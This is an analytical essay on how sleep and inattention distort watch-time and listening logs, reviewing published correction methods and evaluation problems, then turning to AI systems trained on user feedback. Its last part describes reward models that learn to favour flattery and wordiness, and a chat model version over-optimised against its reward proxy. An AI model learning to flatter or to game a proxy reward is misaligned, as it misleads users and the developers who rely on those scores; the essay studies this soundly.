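A night of noise could once earn seven times as much as a night of songs, but now earns about a third as much. Under the rule, payment still doesn't depend on whether anyone is listening. A student who plays rain to concentrate generates streams paid at a fifth of the music rate, even though someone who sleeps through eight hours of songs generates 137 streams at the full rate.

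Podcasts earn money from advertising instead of this pool. Spotify's algorithms were built to promote talk over music, but they also promoted white noise podcasts because the company counted them as talk. Radio Ink reported that people played these podcasts for 3 million hours a day as of January 2023, partly because of that promotion. Some makers earned up to $18,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Spotify white noise podcasters can make $18k a month*.

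In an internal document obtained by Bloomberg, Spotify estimated that steering listeners from the shows to other content would add $38 million to its annual gross profit. That is about 3.5 cents per hour of listening, at 3 million hours a day. Spotify considered removing the shows from its talk feeds and banning new ones, but a spokesperson quoted by TipRanks said that the proposal "did not come to fruition". The estimate covers what those hours cost Spotify and does not measure their value to listeners.

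Spotify's *Functional music* explains that the company's editors build playlists of sleep sounds, light piano and meditation beats around what people already search for, then add and remove tracks according to how listeners engage with them. Much of this music comes from production companies, often at lower royalty rates, so background listening can also cost Spotify less. The editors probably count skips against a track, but listeners who have fallen asleep don't skip, so a low skip rate late in a sleep playlist is weak evidence that people like the tracks.

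### The case for audio that people ignore

Spotify argues that people who choose functional music want background sound for focus or relaxation, and that those who want artful ambient music will look for it. The company has a financial interest in that argument, but listeners make it too.

In *Sleep With Me is the cleverest podcast I barely listen to*, Newman (2026) describes falling asleep to rambling comic stories almost every night, usually within 15 minutes. Newman pays for an ad-free version, chooses episodes to suit the evening's mood, and often restarts the podcast after waking in the night. Most of the audio goes unheard, but there is good evidence that Newman wants the podcast in the moment (the choice of episode), endorses it on reflection (the payment and the article), and benefits from it (the account of sleeping better).

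Content made for sleep is a serious problem for any attempt to replace watch time with attentive minutes, which the earlier example of two videos used as the measure of true reward. Suppose a listener tries two 90-minute podcasts meant to help people sleep, and falls asleep after 10 minutes of the first but only after 60 minutes of the second. Both play to the end, so watch time scores each at 90 minutes. The first podcast worked better because the listener stopped paying attention sooner, but attentive minutes favour the second by six to one.

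What plays after listeners fall asleep can still affect them. Steady noise may cover street sounds all night, and a sudden change can wake someone, as the glitching narrator did. Jason Stephenson, whose sleep meditation channel has 3.21 million subscribers, started a petition against advertisements at the end of such videos because the advertisements startle people. One viewer told SBS that sleep videos "really changed my life". YouTube's *The sound of focus* (2025) celebrates long, looping videos for sleep and concentration as "perfect for background use" and mentions one channel with more than 4.8 billion views.

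These cases show that inattention is not evidence that a recording lacks value. But some unattended minutes may still have none. Newman chose the podcast for a purpose, whereas the 404 Media reporter was already asleep when autoplay started Sleepless Historian. A person's need for sound at night is also weak evidence about which recording should meet it. If ten rain recordings would have worked equally well, playing one of them for eight hours is no reason to rank it above the other nine. And someone who sleeps to lectures on medieval medicine may not want to see more of them at lunchtime.

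Content can matter even to a drowsy listener. The 404 Media reporter sometimes felt that it made no difference, but remembered a good deal from history podcasts heard while dozing off and often looked things up the next day. An inaccurate AI script could harm such a listener even if it helped them sleep. The videos had met the reporter's need for sound at night, but in daylight the reporter recognised them as AI-made and said they would rather support people who know their subject.

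### What could separate useful sound from unwanted playback

A service can record whether the listener or an algorithm chose an item. The Quietus' *How Spotify Is Taking Crumbs From Quietus Artists’ Tables* reports that Deezer, a French music service, pays more for tracks people actively seek out than for tracks an algorithm delivers, and pays nothing for noise because it supplies its own. Newman's episodes would count as sought out, but the reporter's 3 a.m. video would not. The distinction is less clear for playlists, since a listener who selects "sleep sounds" has chosen the purpose but perhaps none of the tracks.

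Sleep timers are also informative. Gold sets one for 15 minutes, which shows that the listener expects to be asleep soon and has no use for the hours that would follow. Newman wakes in the middle of the night and restarts the podcast, and that deliberate action is much better evidence of wanting it on than the six hours of playback around it. The reporter took out the headphones, which might suggest the opposite, but it could also mean that they were uncomfortable.

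Coming back the next night is harder to interpret, because a listener whose home page is full of Sleepless Historian may tap one of its videos just because it is nearest to their thumb. A service could test this by offering two videos at bedtime, one from the channel that autoplay picked overnight and one from a channel the person used to choose, in random order and with AI narration clearly labelled. The timing matters because a person who ignores rain sounds at noon may still want them at midnight. A listener who keeps picking the AI history in this test has a use for it, even if they never hear its second hour. If they keep choosing the French Whisperer instead, they have rejected the AI history while awake, even if the log shows many hours of it.

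## Correcting viewing logs for inattention

A bedtime test of two videos can show what one listener wants, but streaming services have millions of users and already hold years of logs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to correct the logs. They can't observe the viewer from logs alone, so each method depends on an assumption about how attentive and inattentive people behave.

### Discounting shows that follow one another

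Hu and colleagues worked with four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes. They turned each record into two numbers. The preference $p$ is 1 if a household watched any of a programme and 0 if it watched none. The confidence $c$ sets how much a wrong prediction of that preference counts in training:

$$c = 1 + \alpha r,$$

where $r$ is the number of times the household watched the programme in full. They found that $\alpha = 40$ worked well. An error about a programme that the household never watched then counts once, while an error about one it watched in full counts 41 times.

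This split improved the predictions. Hu and colleagues ranked the programmes for each household, then calculated the average position in that ranking of the programmes it watched the following week. A random ranking would place them 50% of the way down the list on average. A model trained to predict $r$ directly placed them at 13.4%, one trained on $p$ alone at 10.5%, and one that used both preference and confidence at 8.6%.

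Confidence weighting can make sleep more harmful, though. Six episodes that play to a sleeping viewer give a series a confidence of 241, against 41 for a series that someone watched attentively once. Hu and colleagues noticed that many boxes stayed on one channel for hours, and suspected that the viewers were asleep or busy. They therefore multiplied $r$ for the $t$-th show after a channel change by

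$$\frac{e^{-(at-b)}}{1+e^{-(at-b)}}, \qquad a = 2,\ b = 6.$$

The table applies this discount to someone who started a drama at 10:00 and fell asleep at 10:20, counting from when they pressed play.

| Episode | Weight | Minutes counted | Minutes watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 44 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 0 |

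The night now counts as 125 minutes instead of 300, closer to the truth but still six times too high. The discount is based on the assumptions that pressing a button shows attention and that attention then fades at the same rate for everyone. It gives the sleeper almost full credit for the first two episodes. When a fan watches five favourite programmes in a row on one channel, the discount removes half the credit overall and nearly all the credit for the fifth.

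Hu and colleagues do not report how well their system worked without the discount, so its separate effect is unknown. It may have been small. Some video recorders had taped the same programme for many hours a day, which pushed $r$ into the hundreds, so for the television data they switched to a logarithmic formula:

$$c = 1 + \alpha \log(1 + r/\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-8}.$$

Because $\epsilon$ is so small, large changes in $r$ have little effect on confidence. For a fifth show that played in full, the discount cuts $r$ from 1 to 0.018, but the logarithm falls only from 18.4 to 14.4, so confidence drops by at most 22%. The preference stays at 1 because $r$ is still above zero, so the fifth show still counts as one the household likes. Hu and colleagues mention that a system could require a minimum $r$ before setting the preference to 1. A minimum of 0.2 would exclude the fourth and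 later shows, if each were a different programme.

### Limiting how long a session counts

A *session cap* is simpler: the service stops counting after a fixed time. In the earlier example, everyone watches video A for 10 minutes, while 900 people leave video B after 2 minutes and 100 sleep through 300 minutes of it. With a cap of 60 minutes, B's average falls from 31.8 minutes to

$$\frac{900 \times 2 + 100 \times 60}{1{,}000} = 7.8,$$

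which puts A back in front. Any cap below 82 minutes would do this. A 60-minute cap does not make the ranking safe, however, because B overtakes A again if more than about 14% of its viewers sleep through it.

The cap penalises long videos that people watch attentively. If everyone who starts a three-hour concert film stays awake to the end, the film gets credit for 60 minutes, the same as a film that everyone abandons after an hour. Live sport and long interviews lose credit in the same way. A service could raise the cap for longer videos, but six-hour sleep documentaries would then regain most of their advantage. Discarding every session that reaches the cap instead would give B its correct average of 2 minutes among waking viewers, but would remove everyone who finished the concert film.

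Companies that estimate television audiences from set-top boxes have a similar problem, because a box can go on reporting a channel after someone turns off the television. They often edit the data to end a viewing session after a long period without a button press. This rule has the same weakness as a cap, since people who enjoy a long programme may not touch the remote either. But the companies can adjust the time limit by comparing their estimates with data from a smaller group of homes where meters or cameras show who is in the room. They can then set different limits for a late-night news channel and an afternoon film.

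### Idle prompts and sleep timers

Some services pause after several episodes without a button press and ask whether anyone is still watching. If the prompt appears after three episodes, the sleeper's log ends at 150 minutes instead of 300. An unanswered prompt also gives the service a reason to doubt that the person watched all three episodes, though it doesn't show when they stopped. An answer shows that someone is awake and near the remote, but they may have spent the previous hour cooking.

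Prompts asking whether anyone is still watching could give better information if the service varied their timing at random. Suppose 10% of viewers fail to answer a prompt after one episode, and 30% of a similar group fail to answer after three. The 20-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share who stopped watching in between. It would be too high if some of them were awake and chose to stop when the prompt appeared. The prompts would also annoy some viewers and wake others when the sound stopped.

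A sleep timer lets people decide in advance when playback should stop. In *If long-form YouTube videos are your bedtime ritual*, Gutelle reported on a YouTube experiment that offered one to paying subscribers. They could set playback to pause after 10, 15, 20, 30, 45 or 60 minutes, or at the end of the video. Gutelle thought the timer would be most useful for podcasts, because listeners would keep their place, and noted that some soundscapes don't need to stop.

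A sleep timer keeps false minutes out of the log, so the service doesn't have to estimate them afterwards, but it only works for people who expect to fall asleep and remember to set it. Timer data could also help correct other people's logs. If many listeners set timers for a podcast, the service has good reason to doubt long overnight plays of it by people who didn't.

### Correcting for length and deciding time

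Most research on correcting watch time deals with viewers who are awake. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, by Haiyuan Zhao and colleagues, corrects for duration bias and for "noisy watching", which here means the time people take to decide whether they like a video.

Let $w^+$ be the average watch time of interested viewers for videos of a given length, and $w^-$ the average for uninterested viewers. If $p$ is now the probability that a particular person is interested, their expected watch time is

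$$w = p\,w^+ + (1-p)\,w^-.$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{w-w^-}{w^+-w^-}.$$

Suppose interested people watch 60-second videos for an average of 40 seconds, and uninterested people for 10. Someone who watches for 25 seconds gets a $p$ of $15/30 = 0.5$. For three-minute videos, the averages might be 100 and 20 seconds. The same 25 seconds then gives a $p$ of $5/80$, or about 0.06, because uninterested people watch for almost as long.

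The log does not record who was interested, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the two averages from the pattern of watch times. For videos of exactly 30 seconds, for example, their data from the video app Kuaishou have one cluster of short plays and another of long ones. A *Gaussian mixture model* fits two overlapping bell curves to the watch times. The centre of the curve for short plays is the estimate of $w^-$, and the centre of the curve for long plays is the estimate of $w^+$. Zhao and colleagues then smooth the estimates across videos of similar length, and replace the straight-line formula for $p$ with a curve that is less sensitive to errors in the estimates.

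This method assumes that people who keep a video playing are interested in it. Someone who sleeps through a 60-second video gets a $p$ of $50/30$, or 1.67, which the method caps at 1. It treats the sleeper as certainly interested, since the sleeper spent no time deciding to leave. The experiments used videos of no more than four minutes, so they show little about what would happen with a six-hour documentary.

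Zhao and colleagues tested the method for a week on the video feed in Huawei's browser. One group of users received recommendations from the existing system, and another from the same system trained on corrected watch time. The second group had 8.35% more "valid views" (roughly, plays that pass a minimum length) and a 4.81% higher completion rate. Its average watch time was 1.31% higher, but daily results ranged from 4% lower to 7.4% higher. These users may well have received videos they liked better, but the measures could not show whether the method had reduced errors from inattention, because a sleeping person can also produce valid views, complete plays and watch time.

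### Newer corrections

In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, convert watch time from seconds to ranks. They compare each play with other people's plays of the same video, so a play longer than 70% of them scores 0.7. They also compare it with the same person's plays of videos of similar length, and combine the two scores. This removes some differences that have little to do with interest, such as one person's habit of watching everything for longer than most people do.

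In the two-video example, the comparison within each video would give both videos an average score of one half, if equally long plays share a rank. This removes B's false lead over A, but it also hides A's real lead. The 100 people who slept through B have its longest plays, so they score about 0.95, as if they liked it most. A recommender trained on these scores could learn to show B to people like them. The comparison within each person's history should help more with habitual sleepers, because if half of someone's plays run to the end, each complete play scores only about 0.75.

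In a live test, the combined method increased watch time by 0.32% and reduced the skip rate by 0.86%. The number of days people used the app rose by 0.03%.

*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) models watch times with a mixture of exponential and bell-shaped curves. It also describes an earlier method called counterfactual watch time, which treats the end of a video as an interruption. Someone who finishes a ten-second clip might have watched a longer one for more time, so the method estimates how long they would have continued. This makes sense for a viewer who is awake, but the method would also count a sleeping viewer's complete play as interest in watching more.

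"Debiasing" can also mean correcting predictable errors in a forecast of watch time, which does not remove inattention. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the word this way in describing a system at Kuaishou that multiplies an existing prediction of watch time by a correction factor. The target is still the watch time in the log. Suppose a video typically logs 40 minutes at midnight, viewers are awake for only 15 of them, and the existing model predicts 25. A successful correction moves the prediction towards 40, further from the 15 minutes that viewers were awake.

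The system reduced the average prediction error on production logs by 12.57%, and time spent per device rose by 0.65%, 0.24% and 0.20% in three live tests. Kuaishou then deployed it to all traffic at the three recommender stages it had tested. If sleep makes some long plays predictable, better forecasts could lead Kuaishou to recommend more videos that people sleep through.

### Estimating attention from button presses

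Music researchers have tried to estimate listeners' attention. In *Modeling User Attention in Music Recommendation*, Dai, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that 91% of the feedback in Huawei's music app was passive, meaning that a song played automatically and the listener did nothing. The rest came from actions such as likes, skips and downloads. Listeners acted on the next song 56% of the time after one of these actions, compared with 5% of the time after a passive play.

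Dai and colleagues assume that anyone who presses a button is paying attention to the song, while someone who does nothing may or may not be. This is an example of *positive-unlabelled learning*, in which a system has confirmed examples of one class and a large group of unknowns. Their model uses the relationship

$$P(\text{action}) = P(\text{attention}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{attention}).$$

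The log shows that people press a button during about 8.8% of songs, but it doesn't show the two factors on the right. The same rate would result if people were attentive for 88% of songs and pressed a button during a tenth of those, or if they were attentive for only 18% and pressed one during half of those.

Dai and colleagues separate the factors by training two neural networks in turn, each using the other's latest estimates. They prove that each network's training target is right on average if the other factor is known, but in practice neither is. To distinguish which factor explains a change in behaviour, they let recent button presses affect the chance of acting but not the estimate of attention. This is hard to reconcile with their own explanation that presses come in runs because people who have recently pressed a button are more likely to be listening.

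The estimated attention $\hat a$ then determines the weight of each auto-played song in training:

$$\text{weight} = 1-(\hat a+1)^{-\gamma}.$$

The best results came from a mild correction, with $\gamma$ at about 15. At that setting, a song with a 10% estimated chance of attention keeps 76% of its full weight, and only songs with a chance close to zero lose most of theirs.

The gain in accuracy was small too. Dai and colleagues measured how often a recommender scored a song with positive feedback above one with negative feedback. Random guessing would score 50%. Their strongest recommender scored 79.42% without the correction and 79.52% with it. Two simpler rules made almost no difference. One assumes that attention decays exponentially after each button press, and the other treats listeners as inattentive only after ten songs without a press.

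A third rule, which treats every auto-played song as unheard, reduced the score to 55%. Dai and colleagues conclude that passive plays contain valuable information. This is plausible, since people listen to songs without pressing anything, but the test may explain part of the drop. The paper's labels count auto-played songs as positive, so a model that ignores them in training will score badly if the test includes them.

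Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check their attention estimates directly, because nobody knows which songs people were listening to. Instead, they ran a week-long live test, in which play time and the number of plays both rose by more than 2%, but unattended play also inflates both measures. A study that compared the estimates with camera recordings could provide a direct check.

### Inferring what the listening is for

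A low attention estimate can also lead to the wrong conclusion about why someone is playing music, because a person who plays quiet piano music while working has good reason to ignore it. *Modeling Activity-Driven Music Listening with PACE* (2024) studies "soundtracking", the use of music to accompany an activity, as when a student listens to lo-fi music while studying but usually prefers other songs. The researchers used a model to look for weekly patterns in people's listening and asked customers of a streaming service which activities they do to music.

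If the student plays lo-fi every weekday afternoon, a recommender could use those plays as evidence of what suits studying and leave them out of its estimate of the student's general taste. It would then recommend lo-fi on weekday afternoons without filling the student's Saturday night recommendations with it.

The method infers a purpose from regular timing, but that timing may also come from a devoted fan who sits down every Friday evening to listen to a new album. As with rain sounds at bedtime, even a correct guess about the purpose does not show which recording served it best.

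*Beyond the past* (2025) takes a stricter approach. It uses nearly 900 million Deezer plays by more than four million people, and includes only tracks that listeners selected themselves. The researchers wanted to avoid bias from Deezer's recommendations, and thought active choices were better evidence of intent. This filter excludes tracks that an algorithm plays to a sleeping listener, but also recommended tracks that become favourites. It works best for studying tastes that people already know they have. It also doesn't show how long people paid attention, since a selected track counts after 30 seconds of play, even if the listener has left the room.

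### Testing a correction against the same logs

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding part of the log, often the most recent days, and checking how well the model predicts it. If the hidden part also contains unattended play, the test rewards the model for predicting that play, so a more accurate correction can score worse. Suppose one model correctly estimates that people watch video A for 10 minutes and video B for 1.8. The log gives averages of 10 and 31.8, so the test records an error of 30 minutes for B. A second model that predicts the logged averages gets a perfect score.

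This affects several of the results above. Hu and colleagues tested their model against what the boxes played the following week. They excluded programmes that a household had already watched and any viewing of less than half a programme, but these exclusions don't remove a new programme that played to the end while the viewer slept. They say in closing that the standard test measures how well a model predicts future behaviour, which is not the purpose of a recommender. They found it hard to see how to measure that purpose without in-depth user studies and surveys.

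Zhao and colleagues wanted to test against people's true interest but had too few likes and other explicit reactions. They instead counted a person as interested in a video of up to 18 seconds if they played all of it, and in a longer one if they played more than 18 seconds. This measure is more informative than total watch time because one long play can't dominate the results, but it still counts people as interested if they fell asleep while the video played. Liu and colleagues also relied on logged watch times, scoring their model on how well it ranked plays in the same order.

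Live tests avoid the hidden-log problem, but if a company counts more playback as success, a system can still do better in the test by finding more sleeping viewers. The rise in active days that Liu and colleagues report is better evidence, because a person usually has to open the app again on another day. However, a session that runs past midnight might count as activity on two days.

Diaz (2021), in *On Evaluating Session-Based Recommendation with Implicit Feedback*, points out that autoplay also affects tests of new systems. If autoplay starts a poor recommendation, the log contains a wrong label, and a new system loses points for suggesting something better. Diaz suggests comparing logs with surveys, long-term retention and small laboratory studies. For music, he also suggests using playlists people have made by hand for particular situations.

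A playlist called "Sunday cooking" is good evidence that someone wanted those songs for that purpose, even if they barely notice them while cooking. But relatively few people make such lists, and a list records what a person expected to want. Diaz cites research in which people chose "highbrow" films when picking days ahead and "lowbrow" ones when picking on the day. Neither choice is obviously a mistake, so a company that uses playlists as its standard is also deciding how much weight to give plans over impulses.

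Researchers can also use ratings to clean the test data. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) treats an interaction as a false positive if the person later gave the item fewer than three stars out of five. When these interactions were removed from the test data, models trained with the false positives were worse at finding items people liked than models trained without them. A follow-up, *Learning Robust Recommender from Noisy Implicit Feedback* (2021), warns that a model trained with false positives may cause more of them once it is in use.

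Ratings are too scarce to clean all the training data, as the 2020 paper points out, but a test needs far fewer. A service could train on its full log and use the rated items only to check the result. But the people who rate a video are mostly those who stayed awake for it, so the test would show whether they liked it, but not how many others slept through it.

Logs also omit videos that a person never saw. One of these may be the video they would have liked best, but a test counts recommending it as an error. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) found in a simulation that missing data can make a simple list of popular items score higher than a perfect personalised recommender. A recommender corrected for sleep could therefore be marked wrong both for not predicting unattended plays and for recommending good videos that the person had not yet found.

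Changing the design of the test does not reliably solve this. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked a set of models using ordinary logs and again using much more complete feedback from users. They varied how they filtered the logs and which items the models chose from. How well the two rankings agreed depended on the data and the kind of feedback, and no design was best in every case. A company that wants to know whether its correction works would have to collect direct feedback from some of its own users and check whether the same model ranks first on that feedback as in its usual test.

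## Training AI models on what users do

Chatbots and coding assistants also learn from logs of what people do with them. A recommender chooses among existing videos, but a language model writes its answers, so a faulty signal can change what it writes as well as what people see. Inattention also affects the logs differently. Videos can keep playing while a viewer sleeps and add five hours of watch time, whereas a chatbot produces nothing more until the user sends another message. Its log may instead show no reply to an answer nobody read, and other logs may show a reflexive click or code that stays in a project because nobody has looked at it.

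### From a session to a reward

Suppose a programmer asks an AI assistant to fix the dates on a booking page. The assistant proposes an edit, and the programmer accepts it, asks for something else, and comes back the next day. The assistant's developer can turn each of these events into a number for training the model.

| Event in the log | Usual reading | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another message within minutes | The reply was engaging | The reply missed the point, so the person asks again |
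| Thumbs-up | The answer was good | The person is being polite |
| Copied answer | The answer was useful | The person wants to check it elsewhere |
| Accepted edit | The code was right | The person pressed the key by habit |
| Edit still in the project later | The code worked | Nobody has opened the file |
| Return the next day | The product is valuable | The problem is still unsolved |

Some developers use a user's action, such as a click, as the reward, and others train a reward model to predict it. Either way, the system learns what tends to come before a click, whatever the reason for it.

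A user's next message contains more information than a click. A reply such as "no, I meant the other page" shows both that something went wrong and what it was. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such replies in two collections of real conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training models on the content of these replies improved their performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

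### Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, and Meta measured its breadth and depth in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which a user chatted, so someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the total amount of engagement, such as messages sent, among people who chatted at all.

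Nobody can calculate directly how a small change to a model's settings will affect next week's chatting, so Meta trained reward models as substitutes. The main one, the preference model, learned from paid annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. It gives each reply a score $r$, and training fits the scores to the annotators' choices through

$$P(\text{reply 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

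Smaller models predicted whether users would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, react to it with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, or write feedback. In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. This agreement is limited support, since the preference model matched annotators' choices only 65% of the time in live chats, and two models can agree because they share a mistake. The smaller models' scores also tended to rise from version 7 to version 12, even though version 12 failed.

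The table shows that failure next to three more successful versions. A "win rate" is how often the preference model scores the new version's reply above the previous version's reply to the same prompt.

| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
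| V13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |

V12 had the highest score on users' prompts, but the people who chatted with it chatted slightly less. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards replies that the preference model could not judge reliably. They recommend keeping win rates below 65% and write that later versions did so, but V14 reached 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. The 27-point gap between V12's two win rates looks like a better warning sign, although the evidence for it is a single failure. Meta's mistake was to optimise too much against a model of annotators' choices, so V12 is not evidence of inattention.

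The models of user behaviour had faults of their own. Nie and colleagues report four biases:

- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the final answer, so the thumbs-up model favoured wordy answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ended, when phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the model favoured flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the type of conversation. If romantic role-play gets nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down and image requests get one for one, a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising romance, without judging the reply.
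- The models relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation. If the previous reply delighted someone, the next one got a high score too.

None of these findings is about attention. Users may give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat out of habit, and may skip it on a clarifying question because they are busy answering. Meta reports no test of why people clicked. The signal for whether users continue is also flawed, because it counts a user who complains within ten minutes as a success and one who leaves satisfied as a failure.

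Because of these biases and the V12 failure, Meta did not use the behaviour models as rewards in reinforcement learning. It used them as extra scores in *rejection sampling*, where a model writes several replies to a prompt, reward models rank them, and the best becomes a training example if its score is high enough. This limits how far a faulty score can move the model. If 1% of replies are flattering and the system picks the best of eight, a flattering reply is available for at most

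$$1-0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

of prompts, however highly the score rates flattery. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, since each update can make flattering replies more common and so give the next update more of them to reward. The ceiling applies to one round only, though. If the next version learned to flatter 7.7% of the time, the same selection could find a flattering reply for 47% of prompts. Meta rebuilt its training examples with each new version, so it still needed other checks.

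### What silence can mean

Most answers get no reaction at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a way to learn from these cases, using copying as their example. They assume that a person copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to act. That gives four groups, of which the log identifies only one:

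| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Silence |
| Dislikes the answer | Silence | Silence |

Let $p$ be the chance that the person likes the answer and $t$ the chance that they are inclined to act. If the two are independent for a given answer, the chance of a copy is $pt$, and the chance that a silent person liked the answer is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}.$$

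Suppose people like 80% of a chatbot's factual answers and 80% of its small talk, and copy only replies they like. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like but only 5% of the small talk they like, then they liked 29% of the uncopied factual answers and 79% of the uncopied small talk. A system that counts every uncopied reply as disliked would calculate an approval rate of 72% for factual answers and 4% for small talk, although the true rate is 80% for both.

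The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$. A copied answer gets a training label of 1, and a silent one gets the fraction above, calculated from the networks' current estimates. If the estimates are right, the average label is

$$pt \cdot 1 + (1-pt)\cdot\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt} = p,$$

which is what the developer would get by asking everyone whether they liked the answer. This is the sense in which Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased.

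The proof depends on the estimates already being right, and wrong ones can confirm themselves. Suppose people really like 80% of answers and copy a tenth of those, but the networks start out assuming that people like 10% and copy eight-tenths of those. Both versions predict that people copy 8% of answers. Under the wrong assumption, each silent answer gets a label of about 0.02, and the average label comes to

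$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.92 \times 0.022 \approx 0.10,$$

so the network finds its 10% confirmed. The estimates of attention in Huawei's music app had the same weakness. Comparing many kinds of answers may help the networks separate liking an answer from being inclined to act, but nothing in the equations guarantees it.

ImplicitRM did well in tests. Wang and colleagues took three datasets with explicit ratings, hid many of the positive ones to imitate users who stay silent, and checked how well each method recovered the original labels. The table gives $R^2$, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

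| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating silence as dislike, and several older methods also avoid that mistake. A small language model trained with the simplest method's reward model scored 0.84 on HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, compared with 0.93 when trained with ImplicitRM's.

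No users took part in these tests. The researchers simulated users' silence by hiding positive ratings at random, so a liked joke was as likely to be copied as a liked recipe. This simulation leaves out the difference between factual questions and small talk that motivated the method. In UltraFeedback, the "true" preferences are ratings by GPT-4.

ImplicitRM also has no separate category for people who never read the answer. Someone who asks a question and leaves before reading the reply has no opinion of it, but the method still divides their silence between liking and disliking. Inattention is a plausible cause of such silence, and measuring it would take a record of whether people read the answer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers who asked chatbots 1,336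 multi-turn questions. Adding this information raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. The model was still wrong more than a third of the time, and few people would want a chatbot to track their gaze.

### Copying and accepting without approval

ImplicitRM treats every copied answer as a liked one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave misclicks to later research, but deliberate copies can mislead too. People copy an answer to check it against another source, to show a friend that it is wrong, or to test whether code runs.

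If $f$ is the chance that someone copies an answer they don't like, the share of copied answers that people liked is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $t = 0.3$ and $f = 0.1$, a quarter of the copies are of disliked answers. If people copy code just to test it, $f$ equals $t$, the fraction reduces to $p$, and copying is no evidence of preference. The difference $t-f$ is the quantity $J$ that Rad and colleagues used for faulty checkers. Assuming $f$ is zero makes $J$ positive, which rules out the case where training makes the model worse.

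Whether programmers accept a code suggestion seems to depend on more than its quality. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) compared suggestions that developers accepted with ones they rejected. The accepted suggestions went disproportionately to developers who had previously accepted more suggestions and a larger share of them. They also came after longer intervals and in older versions of the editing software. An older version does not improve the suggestions, so at least some of the pattern probably reflects differences between the developers.

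A developer's past acceptance rate could reflect habit or how well the tool suits their work. Someone who writes routine web forms will get better suggestions than someone who writes compilers, and will rightly accept more of them. The comparison therefore makes inattention plausible but does not show it. Approvals of whole sets of changes are ambiguous in the same way. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) found that reviewers often approved agents' changes to build files, which control how software is assembled, with only "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). It interprets the quick approvals and few edits as signs of trust, but reviewers who had not read the changes could leave the same record.

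### Cursor's live training

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains on its users' reactions within hours. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

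$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other parts of the code. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an updated model and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If people otherwise used the editor as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$. The acceptance rate rose almost entirely because the model left out suggestions that people would not have accepted. This made the editor less distracting, but it does not show that the accepted code got better.

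Inattention could raise or lower this reward. If a programmer accepts 30% of bad suggestions by reflex, the average reward for a bad suggestion is 0.05, and the model learns to keep showing them. If another programmer is concentrating on typing and overlooks 80% of good suggestions, the average reward for a good suggestion is -0.05, and the model learns to stop showing them. Cursor reports no measurements of either habit.

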